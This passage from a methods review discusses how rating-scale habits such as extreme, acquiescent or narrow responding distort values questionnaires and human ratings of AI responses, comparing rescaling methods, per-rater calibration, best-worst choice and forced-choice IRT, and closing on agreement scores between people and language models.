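Style and opinion are hardest to tell apart for people who choose the same end point throughout. In *Kernel Causality Among Teacher Self-Efficacy, Job Satisfaction, School Climate, and Workplace Well-Being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021) report that 2,072 of about 18,570 teachers surveyed in nine countries and economies, or 11 percent, gave the highest answer to all 12 questions about their confidence in teaching. A model that treats all countries alike gives these teachers identical scores, whether they are very confident, favor the end points or agree with everything.

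A full values questionnaire helps here because it covers conflicting values. Someone who strongly identifies with both the rule-follower and the rule-breaker is more likely to have a response style than someone who identifies with only one of them. The correction works less well if the traits go together. Each of the two trees gives a correlation between response style and students' opinion of their own reading. When Merhof and colleagues analyzed two positively related reading scales jointly, the gap between these correlations narrowed only from .22 to .19.

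Users who often choose both ends of the scale are also hard to interpret, since they may have either an extreme response style or strong priorities. The model's assumptions about the population favor style as the explanation. About one person in 44 has a tendency toward extreme answers more than two standard deviations above average, but hardly anyone would be that far from average on ten values at once if the values varied independently. The software will therefore attribute much of the spread to style. This is usually a reasonable guess, but it makes the profile too flat for a user who really has strong priorities.

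### Users from outside the sample

If a user's country or language group is missing from the sample, the software moves their scores toward the sample's average instead of their own group's. Suppose people in that country care one standard deviation more about tradition than the people in the sample. With a reliability of .72, their scores will average only 0.72 standard deviations above the sample's, so the typical user there will seem less traditional than they are. Likewise, if their extreme response style is one standard deviation stronger and its estimate has a reliability of .7, about 30 percent of the difference in style will remain uncorrected.

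The items may also work differently in the new group, and a difference in style makes this hard to check. Chen, Jin and Wang (2017), in *Modified Logistic Regression Approaches to Eliminating the Impact of Response Styles*, simulated two groups of 500 people and varied how much the groups differed in extreme style, using a model in which style moves the boundaries between categories closer together or further apart. All 20 items worked the same way in both groups. The standard test for biased items, which compares people with equal total scores, wrongly flagged 6 percent of the items when the groups had the same style and 39 percent when their styles differed a lot. A developer relying on this test might drop or rewrite sound questions.

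The false alarms fell to 8 percent when the test also accounted for how much each person's answers varied. A developer could run this version before offering a questionnaire in a new country, but it requires answers from a few hundred people there, so it can't help the first users.

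## Rescaling people's ratings of AI responses

It is even harder to identify how a person uses the rating scale from ratings of AI responses than from questionnaires, because two people may have rated entirely different responses. A low average may mean that a person scores strictly, dislikes how AI models write, or happened to get worse responses.

### Ratings in the PRISM dataset

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recorded 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries had with 21 language models. After a participant's opening message, up to four models replied, and the participant placed each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored the position as a number from 1 to 100 but never showed participants the number. The model with the highest score continued the conversation, offering two responses per turn. In an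 earlier survey, participants used similar sliders, from 0 to 100, to report how important it was to them that an AI model be, for example, factual or creative.

Kirk and colleagues preferred sliders to a plain choice between responses because sliders show how strongly a person favors one response, and because researchers can turn ratings into rankings but not the reverse. They acknowledge that ratings are noisier and harder to compare between people.

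Scale use is hard to separate from preferences in these data. Participants wrote their own messages, so they generally rated different responses. Refusals lowered the scores, so a person who asked about abortion and got several refusals could look like a strict rater. The spread of a person's ratings is also hard to interpret, because after the opening turn both responses came from the same model, and their scores were closer together than the scores of different models. Someone who had long conversations may therefore seem to use only a narrow part of the scale.

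To rank the 21 models, Kirk and colleagues converted the ratings into wins and losses between pairs of models, with a tie threshold of 5 points. A rater's shift or stretch does not change which response scores higher, but the stretch can change whether the gap exceeds the threshold. Suppose one rater gives two responses 70 and 55, which is a win for the first. A rater with the same opinions but a quarter of the spread would score them 3.75 points apart, which counts as a tie.

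### Five common rescalings

Suppose a person rates four responses 80, 60, 50 and 10. The table shows what five common rescalings do to these ratings and what must be true for the results to be comparable between people.

| Rescaling | Result | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum to maximum: subtract the lowest rating, divide by the range | 1, 0.71, 0.57, 0 | Everyone's best response is equally good, and everyone's worst is equally bad |
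| Within-person standardization | 1.18, 0.39, 0, −1.57 | Everyone's responses are equally good on average and differ equally in quality |
| Dividing by the largest rating | 1, 0.75, 0.63, 0.13 | Everyone's best response is equally good, and zero means the same to everyone |
| Making the ratings sum to one | 0.40, 0.30, 0.25, 0.05 | Everyone has the same total approval to share out, and zero means the same to everyone |
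| Ranks | 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 4th | Only the order matters |

If the person habitually answers 10 points higher, the ratings are 90, 70, 60 and 20. The results of the first two rescalings and the ranks stay the same. Dividing by the largest rating does not remove the shift, so the last response's rescaled rating rises from 0.13 to 0.22.

It is natural to rescale ratings to sum to one when they represent weights, such as how much a system should prioritize helpfulness and brevity. Ratings of 60 for helpfulness and 30 for brevity become weights of 0.67 and 0.33. A person with the same priorities who rates both goals 30 points higher gets 0.60 and 0.40, so the habit of rating high makes the goals look more equal in importance. Someone who rates them 20 and 10 gets the same weights as the first person, even though they may not care much about either goal.

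Minimum-to-maximum rescaling depends heavily on a person's lowest and highest ratings. If the person in the table had never seen the response they rated 10, the response they rated 50 would score 0 instead of 0.57. Using ranks avoids this, but makes the step from 60 to 50 equal to the step from 50 to 10.

The assumptions are more plausible in some studies than in others. *QoNext* (Guo, Wen and colleagues, 2025) studied how users respond to AI answers as the researchers varied their accuracy, wordiness, speed and pauses. Each participant rated 54 answers per session from 1 to 5. Everyone therefore saw a similar mix of good and bad answers, so it was fairly reasonable to standardize each person's ratings. Standardization would be harder to justify in PRISM, where people chose their own topics. Even in *QoNext*, it gives the ratings of a person who hates waiting the same overall spread as those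 of a person who hardly minds anything. Guo and colleagues also dropped raters whose scores had a rank correlation below .5 with the group average, which removes people with unusual enough tastes as well as careless raters.

Some corrections remove less than their users intend. In *IKIWISI* (2025), a study of a tool for judging AI models that interpret images, the researchers noticed that some participants rated generously, some used a narrow range and others used a broad one. They subtracted each participant's mean from that person's ratings, then rescaled all the ratings together to run from 0 to 1. Subtracting the mean removes differences in generosity but not in range, and the rescaling leaves the differences in range because it applies the same formula to everyone.

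### Two raters and two answers

Rescaling can decide which response ranks highest when a system combines several people's ratings. Suppose rater A rates two responses 90 and 10, and rater B rates them 45 and 55.

| Method | Average for the first answer | Average for the second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Raw ratings | 67.5 | 32.5 |
| Dividing by the largest rating | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| Making the ratings sum to one | 0.675 | 0.325 |
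| Minimum to maximum | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Standardization | 0 | 0 |
| Ranks | 1.5 | 1.5 |

With the first three methods, A decides the outcome. With the others, the answers tie.

The same four ratings can arise for different reasons, and whether a tie is fair depends on why A's are so far apart. If the second answer gets the dose of A's medicine wrong, while B just finds the first answer a bit wordy, A has much more at stake and the tie is a mistake. If A uses the whole slider for everything and B always stays near the middle, they may care equally, in which case the tie is right.

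If a system averages raw ratings, A outvotes seven people like B and ties with eight. After standardization, two people like B are enough to outvote A. Averaging raw ratings also rewards exaggeration, because B could win by answering 1 and 100.

More ratings from the same people would help. Suppose A and B both rate four further answers 95, 90, 10 and 5. B evidently uses the whole slider, so the 10-point gap between the original two answers looks like a mild preference. If the system standardizes over all six answers, A's ratings of the original two become +0.96 and −0.96, while B's become −0.14 and +0.14. The first answer now wins, with an average of 0.41 against −0.41 for the second. Standardization now preserves the difference in how much A and B care about this particular choice, but it still assumes that they care equally about the six answers as a whole.

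### A separate line for each rater

Standardization uses only a person's own ratings. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, brings in a reward model, and compares its scores for the responses with the ratings a person gave them. Each person gets a straight line:

rating = offset + slope × reward model's score + noise

Raj used PRISM participants' comparisons between responses to train one reward model for everyone. The offset, which corresponds to the shift, is the rating a person tends to give a response that the reward model scores at zero. The slope, which corresponds to the stretch, is how much the person's rating rises when the model's score rises by one.

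A line based on six ratings is unreliable, so Raj moves each person's offset toward the average offset of all raters:

adjusted offset = *w* × own offset + (1 − *w*) × average offset

*w* = *τ*² ÷ (*τ*² + *V*)

Here *τ*² is the variance of people's true offsets, and *V* is the error variance of this person's estimated offset, which falls as they rate more responses. The slope is adjusted the same way, with its own variances. Raj's estimates for PRISM imply that *w* for the offset is about .56 after six ratings and .91 after 50. So if a person's own offset is 20 points above average, the adjusted one is about 11 points above after six ratings and 18 after 50. IRT scores similarly stay close to the population average when a person has given few answers.

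Raj tested the method on 1,394 PRISM participants with at least six ratings each, using part of each person's ratings to predict the rest. Raj measured the error as root mean square error, which is the typical miss in points on the slider.

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Reward model without calibration | 27.13 |
| One shared line for everyone | 25.52 |
| A separate line for each person | 23.73 |
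| Separate lines, shrunk toward the average | 23.33 |

Most of the improvement over the shared line comes from giving each person a separate line. Shrinking those lines adds another 0.40 points on average and helps most for people with few ratings. Unshrunk lines need about 20 ratings per person to match the shared line, while shrunk lines beat it from five ratings onward. At around three ratings, shrunk lines also do worse than the shared line, so Raj recommends using the shared line until a person has rated five responses.

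A typical error of 23 points on a 100-point slider is still large. The correction also made predictions worse for 28.1 percent of the raters. It pulls people who have given few ratings most strongly toward the average, and Raj recommends checking who they are, since they may come disproportionately from underrepresented groups.

The size of the gain also depends on the test. In the main test, the shrunk lines reduced the error by 8.58 percent compared with the shared line. When Raj predicted the ratings in a conversation using only the person's other conversations, the reduction was 5.88 percent. Ratings in one conversation share a topic and, after the first turn, a model, so part of the gain in the main test may have come from learning how well that conversation was going.

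### Why a person's ranking cannot change

Suppose the reward model gives two responses scores of 1.0 and 0.5. For a person with an offset of 50 and a slope of 10, the predicted ratings are 60 and 55. For a person with an offset of 30 and a slope of 40, they are 70 and 50. The first response gets the higher predicted rating for both people, as it would for anyone with a positive slope. Only one of the 1,394 raters had a negative slope after shrinking, and it was barely negative. In the test, the reward model picked the preferred response in 68.34 percent of pairs, both with the shared line and with the shrunk lines.

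An assistant that generates several replies and shows the user the one with the highest predicted rating would therefore choose the same reply with or without this correction. The correction matters only when a system uses the size of the ratings, for instance to combine several people's ratings or to train a model more strongly on pairs of replies whose ratings differ widely.

Raj also reports one case where the correction seems to help with rankings. Training new models on response pairs relabeled with the calibrated reward raised accuracy on new users' preferences by 8.81 percentage points for one model and 12.90 for another. But calibration cannot reverse the order of two responses rated by the same person. If each pair had a single rater, the uncalibrated reward model would have produced the same labels, and much of the gain may come from relabeling rather than calibration.

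### What the offset and the slope measure

Raj tried shrinking only the offsets, without a separate slope for each person. This reduced the error by 7.46 percent, which was 87 percent of the full gain. Raj reports that this part of the gain appears even when the reward model's scores are shuffled among the responses, so that they carry no information about them. Most of the improvement therefore comes from knowing whether a person tends to give high or low ratings. The separate slopes add about one percentage point, and that part does require a working reward model.

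A person may have a high offset in PRISM because they rate generously, are easily pleased, or got good responses. The last explanation is less of a concern in PluriHarms, where 100 people gave 15,000 ratings of how harmful 150 prompts are, which implies that everyone rated every prompt. Raj's method reduced the error there by 9.66 percent, so people differ in their average ratings even when they judge the same things. They may still differ because some use higher numbers or take harm more seriously. Demographics would not help much in telling these people apart. Of six characteristics that Raj tested in PRISM, including age, region and education, only gender had a clear relationship with the offset, and it explained 1.8 percent of the variance.

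The slope is even harder to interpret because it depends on a person's taste as well as their stretch. Someone will get a slope near zero if they use the whole slider but like different things from the average rater, or if they share the average taste but keep every rating near the middle. Raj attributes most of the variation in slopes to differences in values, because the variation is much larger than rating noise could produce. But lasting differences in stretch would produce the same pattern. And if a person does have unusual taste, shrinking their slope toward the average makes the predictions follow the majority's taste more closely.

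Rescaling with a line also can't correct for people who understand the question differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. They also doubt that every rating expresses a preference, since people asked to rate a routine greeting will do so even if they have no opinion about it. They analyzed PRISM and PluriHarms and found that removing the most inconsistent raters shifted average ratings by 13.2 points and changed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts. These shifts are much larger than one would expect if inconsistency only added random noise. Fitting an offset to such ratings would describe them more accurately but wouldn't make them more meaningful.

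### Reward scales learned from comparisons

Asking people which of two outcomes they prefer avoids the rating scale, but differences in scale can return inside the reward model. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, built a system that infers a preference vector from a few of a user's comparisons and uses it to predict that user's rewards. In their model, the probability that the user prefers outcome A to outcome B is

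exp(reward of A) ÷ (exp(reward of A) + exp(reward of B))

Only the difference between the rewards matters, so rewards of 100 and 50 fit a user's choices as well as 50 and 0. The size of the difference is also hard to estimate for a user who always makes the same choice, because a difference of 5 already gives that choice a probability of 99.3 percent, and a difference of 50 gives it practically 100 percent. Poddar and colleagues found that the rewards their system learned for different users were on vastly different scales. This made it harder to train a single model to act for all the users and to see where they disagreed.

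They solve this by replacing each reward with the average probability that the user would prefer the corresponding outcome to the others in the data. For example, the learned rewards for three outcomes might be 0, 1 and 2 for one user, and 0, 10 and 20 for another.

| | Lowest outcome | Middle outcome | Highest outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| First user, original rewards | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| First user, average probabilities | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
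| Second user, original rewards | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Second user, average probabilities | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The second user's range was ten times as wide as the first user's and is now about 1.6 times as wide. Each user's order of outcomes stays the same, as in Raj's method. The assumption is that a user who prefers one outcome with near certainty should count about the same whether the learned difference is 10 or 100. That seems sensible here, because comparisons provide little evidence about differences that large.

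Poddar and colleagues compared this solution with simpler ones in a simulated maze, where the model had to move to each user's preferred goal. Using probabilities worked best, and dividing each user's rewards by their maximum worked reasonably well, but dividing them by their mean failed badly. One likely reason for this failure is that the zero point of these rewards is arbitrary, so the mean can be negative. For example, rewards of 1 and −2 have a mean of −0.5, and dividing by it gives −2 and 4, which reverses the user's preference. The simulated users had no answering habits, so the experiment shows that mismatched scales can harm training but doesn't test whether response styles do so in practice.

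### Scaling users by what they both judged

Tournesol is a website where volunteers compare pairs of YouTube videos on a slider to decide together which deserve to be recommended more. The software uses each user's comparisons to calculate that user's scores for the videos. Like a reward model trained on ratings of AI responses, it has to combine judgments from people who rated different things. If one user compares only excellent videos and another only bad ones, standardizing each user's scores would make the two sets look equally good.

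*Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2024) describes how Tournesol's software rescales users' scores using videos that two users have both scored. Suppose the reference users put one video two points above another, and a new user puts it four points above. The software would roughly halve the new user's scores, then add a constant to align them with the reference users' scores for the shared videos. The reference users are the 100 who have compared the most videos, among those the system rates as trustworthy enough. Because a malicious user could otherwise gain influence by giving extreme answers, the software uses a form of median instead of a plain average and limits how much any one user can affect the result.

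The software then adjusts everyone's scores together in two steps. It first moves the zero point so that roughly 15 percent of the rated videos fall below it, because people mostly choose to rate good videos and an unrated video gets a zero by default. It then divides the scores by an estimate of their spread that fits 90 percent of them, since some scores are more than 30 standard deviations from the mean.

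The shared videos work somewhat like calibration questions, except that they have no right answer. If a new user really sees a bigger difference between the two videos than the reference users do, the software will treat this as a stretched use of the rating scale and remove it. The reference users are also the most active ones, who may not be typical. But the method at least compares people's ratings of the same thing, which rescaling each person's ratings separately does not.

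The evidence that rescaling works is limited. In simulations, users' preference for rating good videos did the most harm when the software barely rescaled the ratings. Hoang and colleagues did not survey Tournesol's users, although several active users told them that the results had improved. The site had over 10,000 active users and over 190,000 comparisons, or about 19 per user, so many users probably share few videos with the reference group.

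PRISM could support only a rough version of this method. Its participants seldom rated the same response, but each rated 14 of the 21 models on average, so a model could serve as the shared item. However, the same model may answer one person's question well and another's badly.

### Calibration items chosen for disagreement

In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how strongly a person would think a social media post expresses each of Schwartz's 19 values, on a scale from 0 to 6. They had 1,079 Americans rate 30 posts each. Everyone rated a few of the same items, which the researchers chose because people disagreed about them.

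To find the items, they first had 51 people rate the same 30 posts on all 19 values, which gave 570 combinations of a post and a value. They subtracted the average rating of each combination, so that only the disagreements remained, and ran a principal component analysis. The first 25 components captured 86 percent of the variation. For each component, they picked the combination that contributed most to it, which gave 25 questions of the form "To what extent does this post reflect tradition?"

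Epstein and colleagues then trained one prediction model per value. Each was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The inputs were a person's 25 answers and the ratings predicted by a version of GPT-4o that they had trained on posts with high agreement. To test the predictions, they computed the rank correlation between predicted and actual ratings across the 19 values of a post.

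| Comparison with a person's ratings | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without extra training | .165 |
| Another person | .201 |
| Average of the other raters | .260 |
| Trained GPT-4o | .294 |
| Trained GPT-4o with the person's 25 answers | .334 |

These correlations look low partly because most posts express few values. If two people each find only one value in a post, and they find different ones, their ratings correlate at −.05 even though they agree that the other 17 values are absent.

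The increase in correlation from .294 to .334 is small, but it reflects a change in the order of the predictions, which Raj's correction leaves the same. Adding a constant to all 19 predicted ratings, or spreading them out, would not have changed the correlation. The model must have learned that people differ more on some values than on others. Some of these differences probably come from interpretation, since one person may see humility in a post where another sees none. Some reflect the raters' own values. For eight of the 19 values, including achievement and personal security, how much a person held the value helped predict whether they saw it in a post.

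General habits probably contribute too. The personal answers changed the predictions for humility more than for any other value, by 0.77 points on average, although none of the 25 questions was about humility. A tendency to see values everywhere, or to choose high numbers, could explain this. Epstein and colleagues want to predict what a person would answer, so they don't need to separate these causes. A system that used the same 25 answers to find out what the person cares about would need to separate them.

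The gain may also be smaller for new users. Epstein and colleagues tested the models on new posts, but the people who rated those posts had also rated posts in the training data. Twenty-five answers on a seven-point scale are nearly enough to identify a person, so the decision trees could have learned some individual raters' habits from those earlier ratings. Testing the models on people who weren't in the training data would show how much can be inferred about a rater from the 25 answers alone.

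## Question formats that limit response styles

The corrections described so far are applied to answers people have already given. A developer can also change the questions to reduce the effect of a response style, or remove the rating scale it depends on.

### Opposite-worded items

Suppose a questionnaire pairs "It is important to this person to follow traditions" with "It is important to this person to break with old customs". Respondents answer both on a scale from 1 to 6. The software reverses the second answer by subtracting it from 7, then averages the two. The invented respondents below all care about tradition at a level of 5.

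| Respondent | Follow traditions | Break with customs | Second answer reversed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No habit | 5 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Answers one category too high | 6 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Prefers the end points | 6 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Agrees completely with everything | 6 | 6 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Misreads the second portrait | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |

When a questionnaire pairs a statement with its opposite and reverse-scores the second, a mild tendency to agree raises one score and lowers the other by the same amount, so averaging the two cancels it. Averaging doesn't cancel an extreme response style, which pushes both scores in the same direction. If someone agrees with everything, their average is the middle of the scale and doesn't reflect their opinion. The same happens when a careful respondent misreads one of the statements, and that error distorts the average more than a mild tendency to agree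 would have.

*Measuring single constructs by single items* points out that full cancellation requires people to agree equally readily with both wordings, which is unlikely when one of them contains a negation. Swain and colleagues examined nearly 2,000 questionnaire items and found that 81 percent of the reversed ones were made by adding a negation such as "not" or "un-".

Van Sonderen, Sanderman and Coyne (2013), in *Ineffectiveness of Reverse Wording of Questionnaire Items*, argue against reversing items at all. They studied 700 Dutch patients who had filled in a 20-item fatigue questionnaire in which half the items described fitness instead. Matched opposites such as "I feel tired" and "I am rested" agreed no better than two fatigue items with slightly different content, though they should have if reversal did no harm. On average, 5.4 percent of patients gave clearly conflicting answers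 to the matched opposites, and 5.0 percent did so for items worded in the same direction. The gap is small, so this is stronger evidence that reversal didn't help than that it did much harm.

Correcting scores statistically afterward doesn't seem to work well either, as *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores* concludes. The 2025 guidelines in *Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales* accept reversed items as a control for acquiescence but advise using them sparingly and avoiding simple negations.

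A further difficulty with values is that not caring about tradition differs from wanting to break with it. Someone indifferent to tradition could sincerely answer 1 to both portraits and score 3.5, well above the 1 they would get from the first portrait alone. A portrait of a rule-breaker also describes someone who values freedom or excitement, so it partly measures the values on the opposite side of Schwartz's circle.

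### Midpoints and labels

In *The Effect of Rating Scale Format on Response Styles* (2010), Weijters, Cabooter and Schillewaert randomly assigned 1,207 Belgian men to one of eight rating scales. The scales had four to seven categories, with labels on every category or only on the two ends. They measured response styles with 21 unrelated items and counted how often people agreed with both of two opposite statements or disagreed with both.

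| Change to the scale | Net agreement | Extreme answers | Inconsistent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeling every category | Rose | Fell | Fell |
| Adding a midpoint | Rose | Fell | Fell |
| Adding a third degree of agreement and disagreement | No change | Fell | Rose, but only with end labels |

Leaving out the midpoint makes a midpoint response style impossible, but it forces people who would have chosen the midpoint to agree or disagree. Weijters and his coauthors expected people with mixed feelings to resent the forced choice and lean toward disagreement. The inconsistent pairs fit this expectation, since people disagreed with both statements far more often than they agreed with both (39 versus 2 percent).

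Between 22.6 and 60.6 percent of the men agreed with statements about trying or buying a product, depending on the scale. The study had no outside measure of what they intended, so it can't show which figure was closest to the truth, or whether the higher agreement on fully labeled scales reflected bias or more accurate answers.

The Portrait Values Questionnaire already labels all six categories, which should limit extreme answers. It has no midpoint, which can cause inconsistent answers, but this matters less because the questionnaire has no opposite items. In *Extremity in horizontal and vertical Likert scale format responses*, Weijters, Millet and Cabooter found in four experiments that people generally answer more extremely when the categories run down the page instead of across it. If an app stacks the categories on a phone and spreads them out on a laptop, the same user could get a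 more stretched profile on the phone.

Because no single scale suits everybody, Kutscher and Eid (2024) tested letting people choose their own in *Psychometric benefits of self-chosen rating scales over given rating scales*. They had 7,042 online workers answer eight questions about well-being twice, once on an assigned scale with 4, 6 or 11 categories and once on whichever of the three scales they preferred. When people chose the scale, 55 to 58 percent used the categories as intended, an increase of 12 to 15 percent over the assigned scales, but more than four in ten still had some distorting habit.

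### Ranking, paired choice and best-worst choice

Ranking prevents a person from agreeing with every value or giving them all a 6. But ranking 19 values is hard. According to *Review of Best-Worst Scaling Method*, people often have trouble ranking more than seven items, and their rankings of long lists tend to change when they repeat the task.

Paired choice is easier because it presents two values at a time, but the number of pairs grows quickly, from 45 for ten values to 171 for 19. *Online Assessment of Value Preferences by Paired Comparisons* (2008) used all 45 pairs and asked how much more important one value was than the other. Asking how much more gives more information per pair but brings back a rating scale, and with it the extreme and midpoint response styles.

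In best-worst choice, people see a few values at a time and pick the most and the least important. The score for each value is

(times chosen as most important − times chosen as least important) ÷ times shown

Jonas, the invented respondent with high and narrow ratings, gave caring, freedom and security a 6 and tradition a 5, although his true order was caring, freedom, security, tradition. These are his choices from the four possible sets of three:

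| Set | Most important | Least important |
|---|---|---|
| Caring, freedom, security | Caring | Security |
| Caring, freedom, tradition | Caring | Tradition |
| Caring, security, tradition | Caring | Tradition |
| Freedom, security, tradition | Freedom | Tradition |

Each value appears three times. Caring scores 3 ÷ 3 = +1, freedom scores (1 − 0) ÷ 3 = +0.33, security scores −0.33 and tradition scores −1. These scores break the three-way tie. Mara, who has the same priorities, would get the same scores.

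Two people who rank four values in the same order would answer a best-worst question the same way, even if one cared half as much about each value. In every set, the value chosen as most important gains a point and the one chosen as least important loses a point, so the scores always sum to zero, as centered ratings do. This makes the scores ipsative. They can show that a person ranks caring highest, but not how much it matters to them. Software that centers ratings can store each person's average separately, but a best-worst questionnaire never collects that average.

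The gaps between scores are also hard to interpret. Jonas's are equal because he chose consistently, but an equally consistent person with only slight preferences would get the same scores. Someone who often changed their mind or clicked carelessly would have scores closer to zero. The spread therefore depends partly on consistency, which stretches the scores in a new way.

### Best-worst choices compared with ratings

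In *An Alternative Approach to Measuring Schwartz's Values*, Lee, Soutar and Louviere randomly assigned members of an Australian online panel to one of two questionnaires. One group of 202 used a scale from −1 to 7 to rate the 57 items of the Schwartz Value Survey, an older questionnaire that names values directly. The other 404 made best-worst choices from 11 sets of values.

Raw ratings and best-worst choices both put benevolence first and power last. The order of the values around the circle matched Schwartz's theory more closely with best-worst choices (a rank correlation of .99) than with raw ratings (.73). The participants also reported how often they did 20 things that express particular values. Raw ratings produced 86 significant correlations between a value and a behavior that was supposed to express a different value, compared with 28 for best-worst scores and 20 for ratings adjusted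 for each person's average.

Best-worst choice therefore predicted behavior about as well as ratings with an ordinary correction for the mean. The comparison may slightly understate its advantage, because the best-worst group was twice as large, and small correlations reach significance more easily in a large group. The behaviors were also rated, from "never" to "all the time", so a habit of choosing high numbers could have made them correlate with the raw value ratings.

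Lee, Sneddon and colleagues (2019) extended the method to the 19 values and added animal welfare in *Testing and Extending Schwartz Refined Value Theory Using a Best–Worst Scaling Approach*. Results from three samples of 784, 439 and 383 people supported the theory. In the third sample, the researchers also compared the choices with the Portrait Values Questionnaire and with behavior, and confirmed that the scores were reliable on retest. *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* describes the task. People see 21 sets of five values, in which every pair appears together exactly once, and make 42 choices, compared with 57 ratings.

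### Recovering levels from choices

Thurstonian item response theory tries to estimate how high a person's values are, not just their order. It assumes that each item has a certain appeal to the person:

appeal = item's average appeal + loading × value + noise

The person picks whichever item appeals more at that moment. Suppose two items measure different values and have the same average appeal. If both values rise by one unit, the difference in appeal changes by the first item's loading minus the second's. If the loadings are equal, the difference stays the same, so the choice contains no information about the overall level of the two values. Unequal loadings give the level some effect on the choice, and the effect is largest when one item is worded in the opposite direction, which makes its loading negative.

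The table gives the probability of choosing the first item. Values are in standard deviations from the population average. The probabilities are based on the model's usual assumption that each item's appeal has a variance of 1.

| Loadings of the two items | Person average on both values | Person one unit above average on both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.8 and 0.4 | 50% | 64% |
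| 0.6 and −0.6 | 50% | 86% |

The model can also use correlations between values. If people who care about one value usually care about certain others, a person's choices can give some indication of how strongly they hold values overall.

Brown and Maydeu-Olivares (2013), in *How IRT Can Solve Problems of Ipsative Data*, argued that scores from this model avoid the problems of ipsative data. Schulte, Holling and Bürkner (2020), in *Can High-Dimensional Questionnaires Resolve the Ipsativity Issue of Forced-Choice Response Formats?*, tested the claim in simulations where people ranked items in sets of three, with 5 to 30 traits measured. When half the items had negative loadings, both the model and simple counting recovered each person's average level across traits well. When all the loadings had the same sign, the correlation between true and estimated averages never exceeded .85, even with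 30 traits and unusually high loadings, and it was low when the traits were uncorrelated.

Individual scores were also imprecise. With realistic loadings and all items keyed in one direction, the typical error was at best 0.46 standard deviations. For an average person, that gives a 95 percent interval from −0.90 to +0.90, a range that includes 63 percent of the population. The model still improved on simple counting, which had a typical error of 0.67 under the same conditions.

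The method therefore works best with many traits, high loadings and items in both directions. Schulte and colleagues warn that mixing directions lets job applicants pick whichever item sounds better. Users of a personal assistant have less reason to do that, but they could still misread the reversed items. Even a successful estimate, like other IRT scores, gives a person's level relative to other people.

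### What forced choices cost

A person who cares equally about two values can give both a 5 on a rating scale. A forced-choice question makes them pick one, and a system that follows their top two values may then act on a preference they don't have. In research that Schulte and colleagues review, people said that forced choices made it harder to express their views accurately. In another study, about a quarter of participants had at least some difficulty keeping three statements in mind.

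Kutscher and Eid also cite evidence that alternatives to rating scales take longer, are less popular and don't always produce better data. Yet the best-worst version in the Australian study shortened the whole questionnaire by 12 minutes on average. These findings are compatible because that version replaced 57 ratings with 22 choices. A full set of paired choices for 19 values would take far longer than either the ratings or the best-worst choices.

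An option's position can also affect whether people choose it. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, summarize survey research in which people favor earlier options when they read a list and later ones when they hear it, though some researchers consider the effect too small to matter. It should matter most when people like the values equally, because they have little other basis for choosing. Showing each value in every position balances the effect across the questionnaire, which requires at least five appearances per value in sets of five.

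Position effects can be much larger when a language model answers on a user's behalf. Didenko and colleagues cite an experiment by Brucks and Toubia in which GPT-4, now an old model, chose the option in the same position up to 92 percent of the time. Brucks and Toubia solved the problem only by averaging over all 32 versions of the prompt.

### The revised European Social Survey scale

The European Social Survey introduced a new values scale in its 2025–26 round. *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes* (Sommer, Dorer and colleagues, 2025) describes its 20 items, two for achievement and one for each of the other 18 values. Every item is a short statement such as "It is important to this person to be humble". Items in the old scale usually had two sentences, so a respondent could agree with one and not the other, and there were separate versions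 for men and women.

Several of these changes should reduce acquiescence. The statements are simpler, and respondents now answer online or on paper instead of to an interviewer. The shared method should also make countries easier to compare.

The developers also tested the items in interviews with 21 people in Arabic, German and Russian. Some Ukrainian refugees asked whether they should answer as they were before the war or as they had become, so the developers changed the instructions to ask how much each person described is like the respondent "now".

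But the response scale is unchanged and all 20 items are worded in the same direction, so researchers still can't tell acquiescence from sincere attachment to every value. Sommer and colleagues have postponed testing measurement invariance until the new data are available.

Using only one item per value makes a personal profile less reliable. The 57-item questionnaire has three items per value, with an average internal consistency of .72, which implies a reliability of only about .46 for a single item. Ties also become more common. Eighteen of the values can each take only six scores, and if a respondent uses only the top two categories, at least nine of those values will have the same score.

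Wording also has more effect when a single portrait represents each value. The portrait for rules describes someone who wants "never to violate rules or regulations", which is a stricter standard than being humble, so a user may rate rules below humility only because of the word "never". Averaging several portraits for each value would reduce this effect.

A developer could use the short scale for a rough profile and then show the user a few best-worst sets of the highest-rated values. The choices would break ties between those values, and the ratings would preserve some information about how much the user cares about values in general.

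## Scale use in scores of agreement between people and models

Scale use also affects the tests that developers and researchers use to judge AI systems. In a common test, they give a model the same survey questions as people and measure how close the answers are. The score depends on both the people's response styles and the model's.

### A score that favors the middle

Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared ten language models with 50,116 people in 30 countries who took part in the European Social Survey in 2023 and 2024. They asked each model questions about values and opinions, including the 21 portraits, 20 times each in English, and kept the most common answer. For each question, they computed

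agreement = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| ÷ number of categories

and then averaged over the 45 items that all ten models had answered.

Moderate answers raise this score even when they carry no information. The table shows agreement on a five-point question for a model that always answers 3 and one that picks an answer at random.

| Person's answer | Model always answers 3 | Model answers at random |
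|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 2 or 4 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 1 or 5 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

A model that always answers 3 and a model that guesses at random both agree more with people who avoid the end points, even though neither model's answers depend on the questions. For a person who uses all five categories equally often, the average agreement is 0.76 for always answering 3 and 0.68 for guessing. A model that has no information about a person therefore scores higher by staying in the middle.

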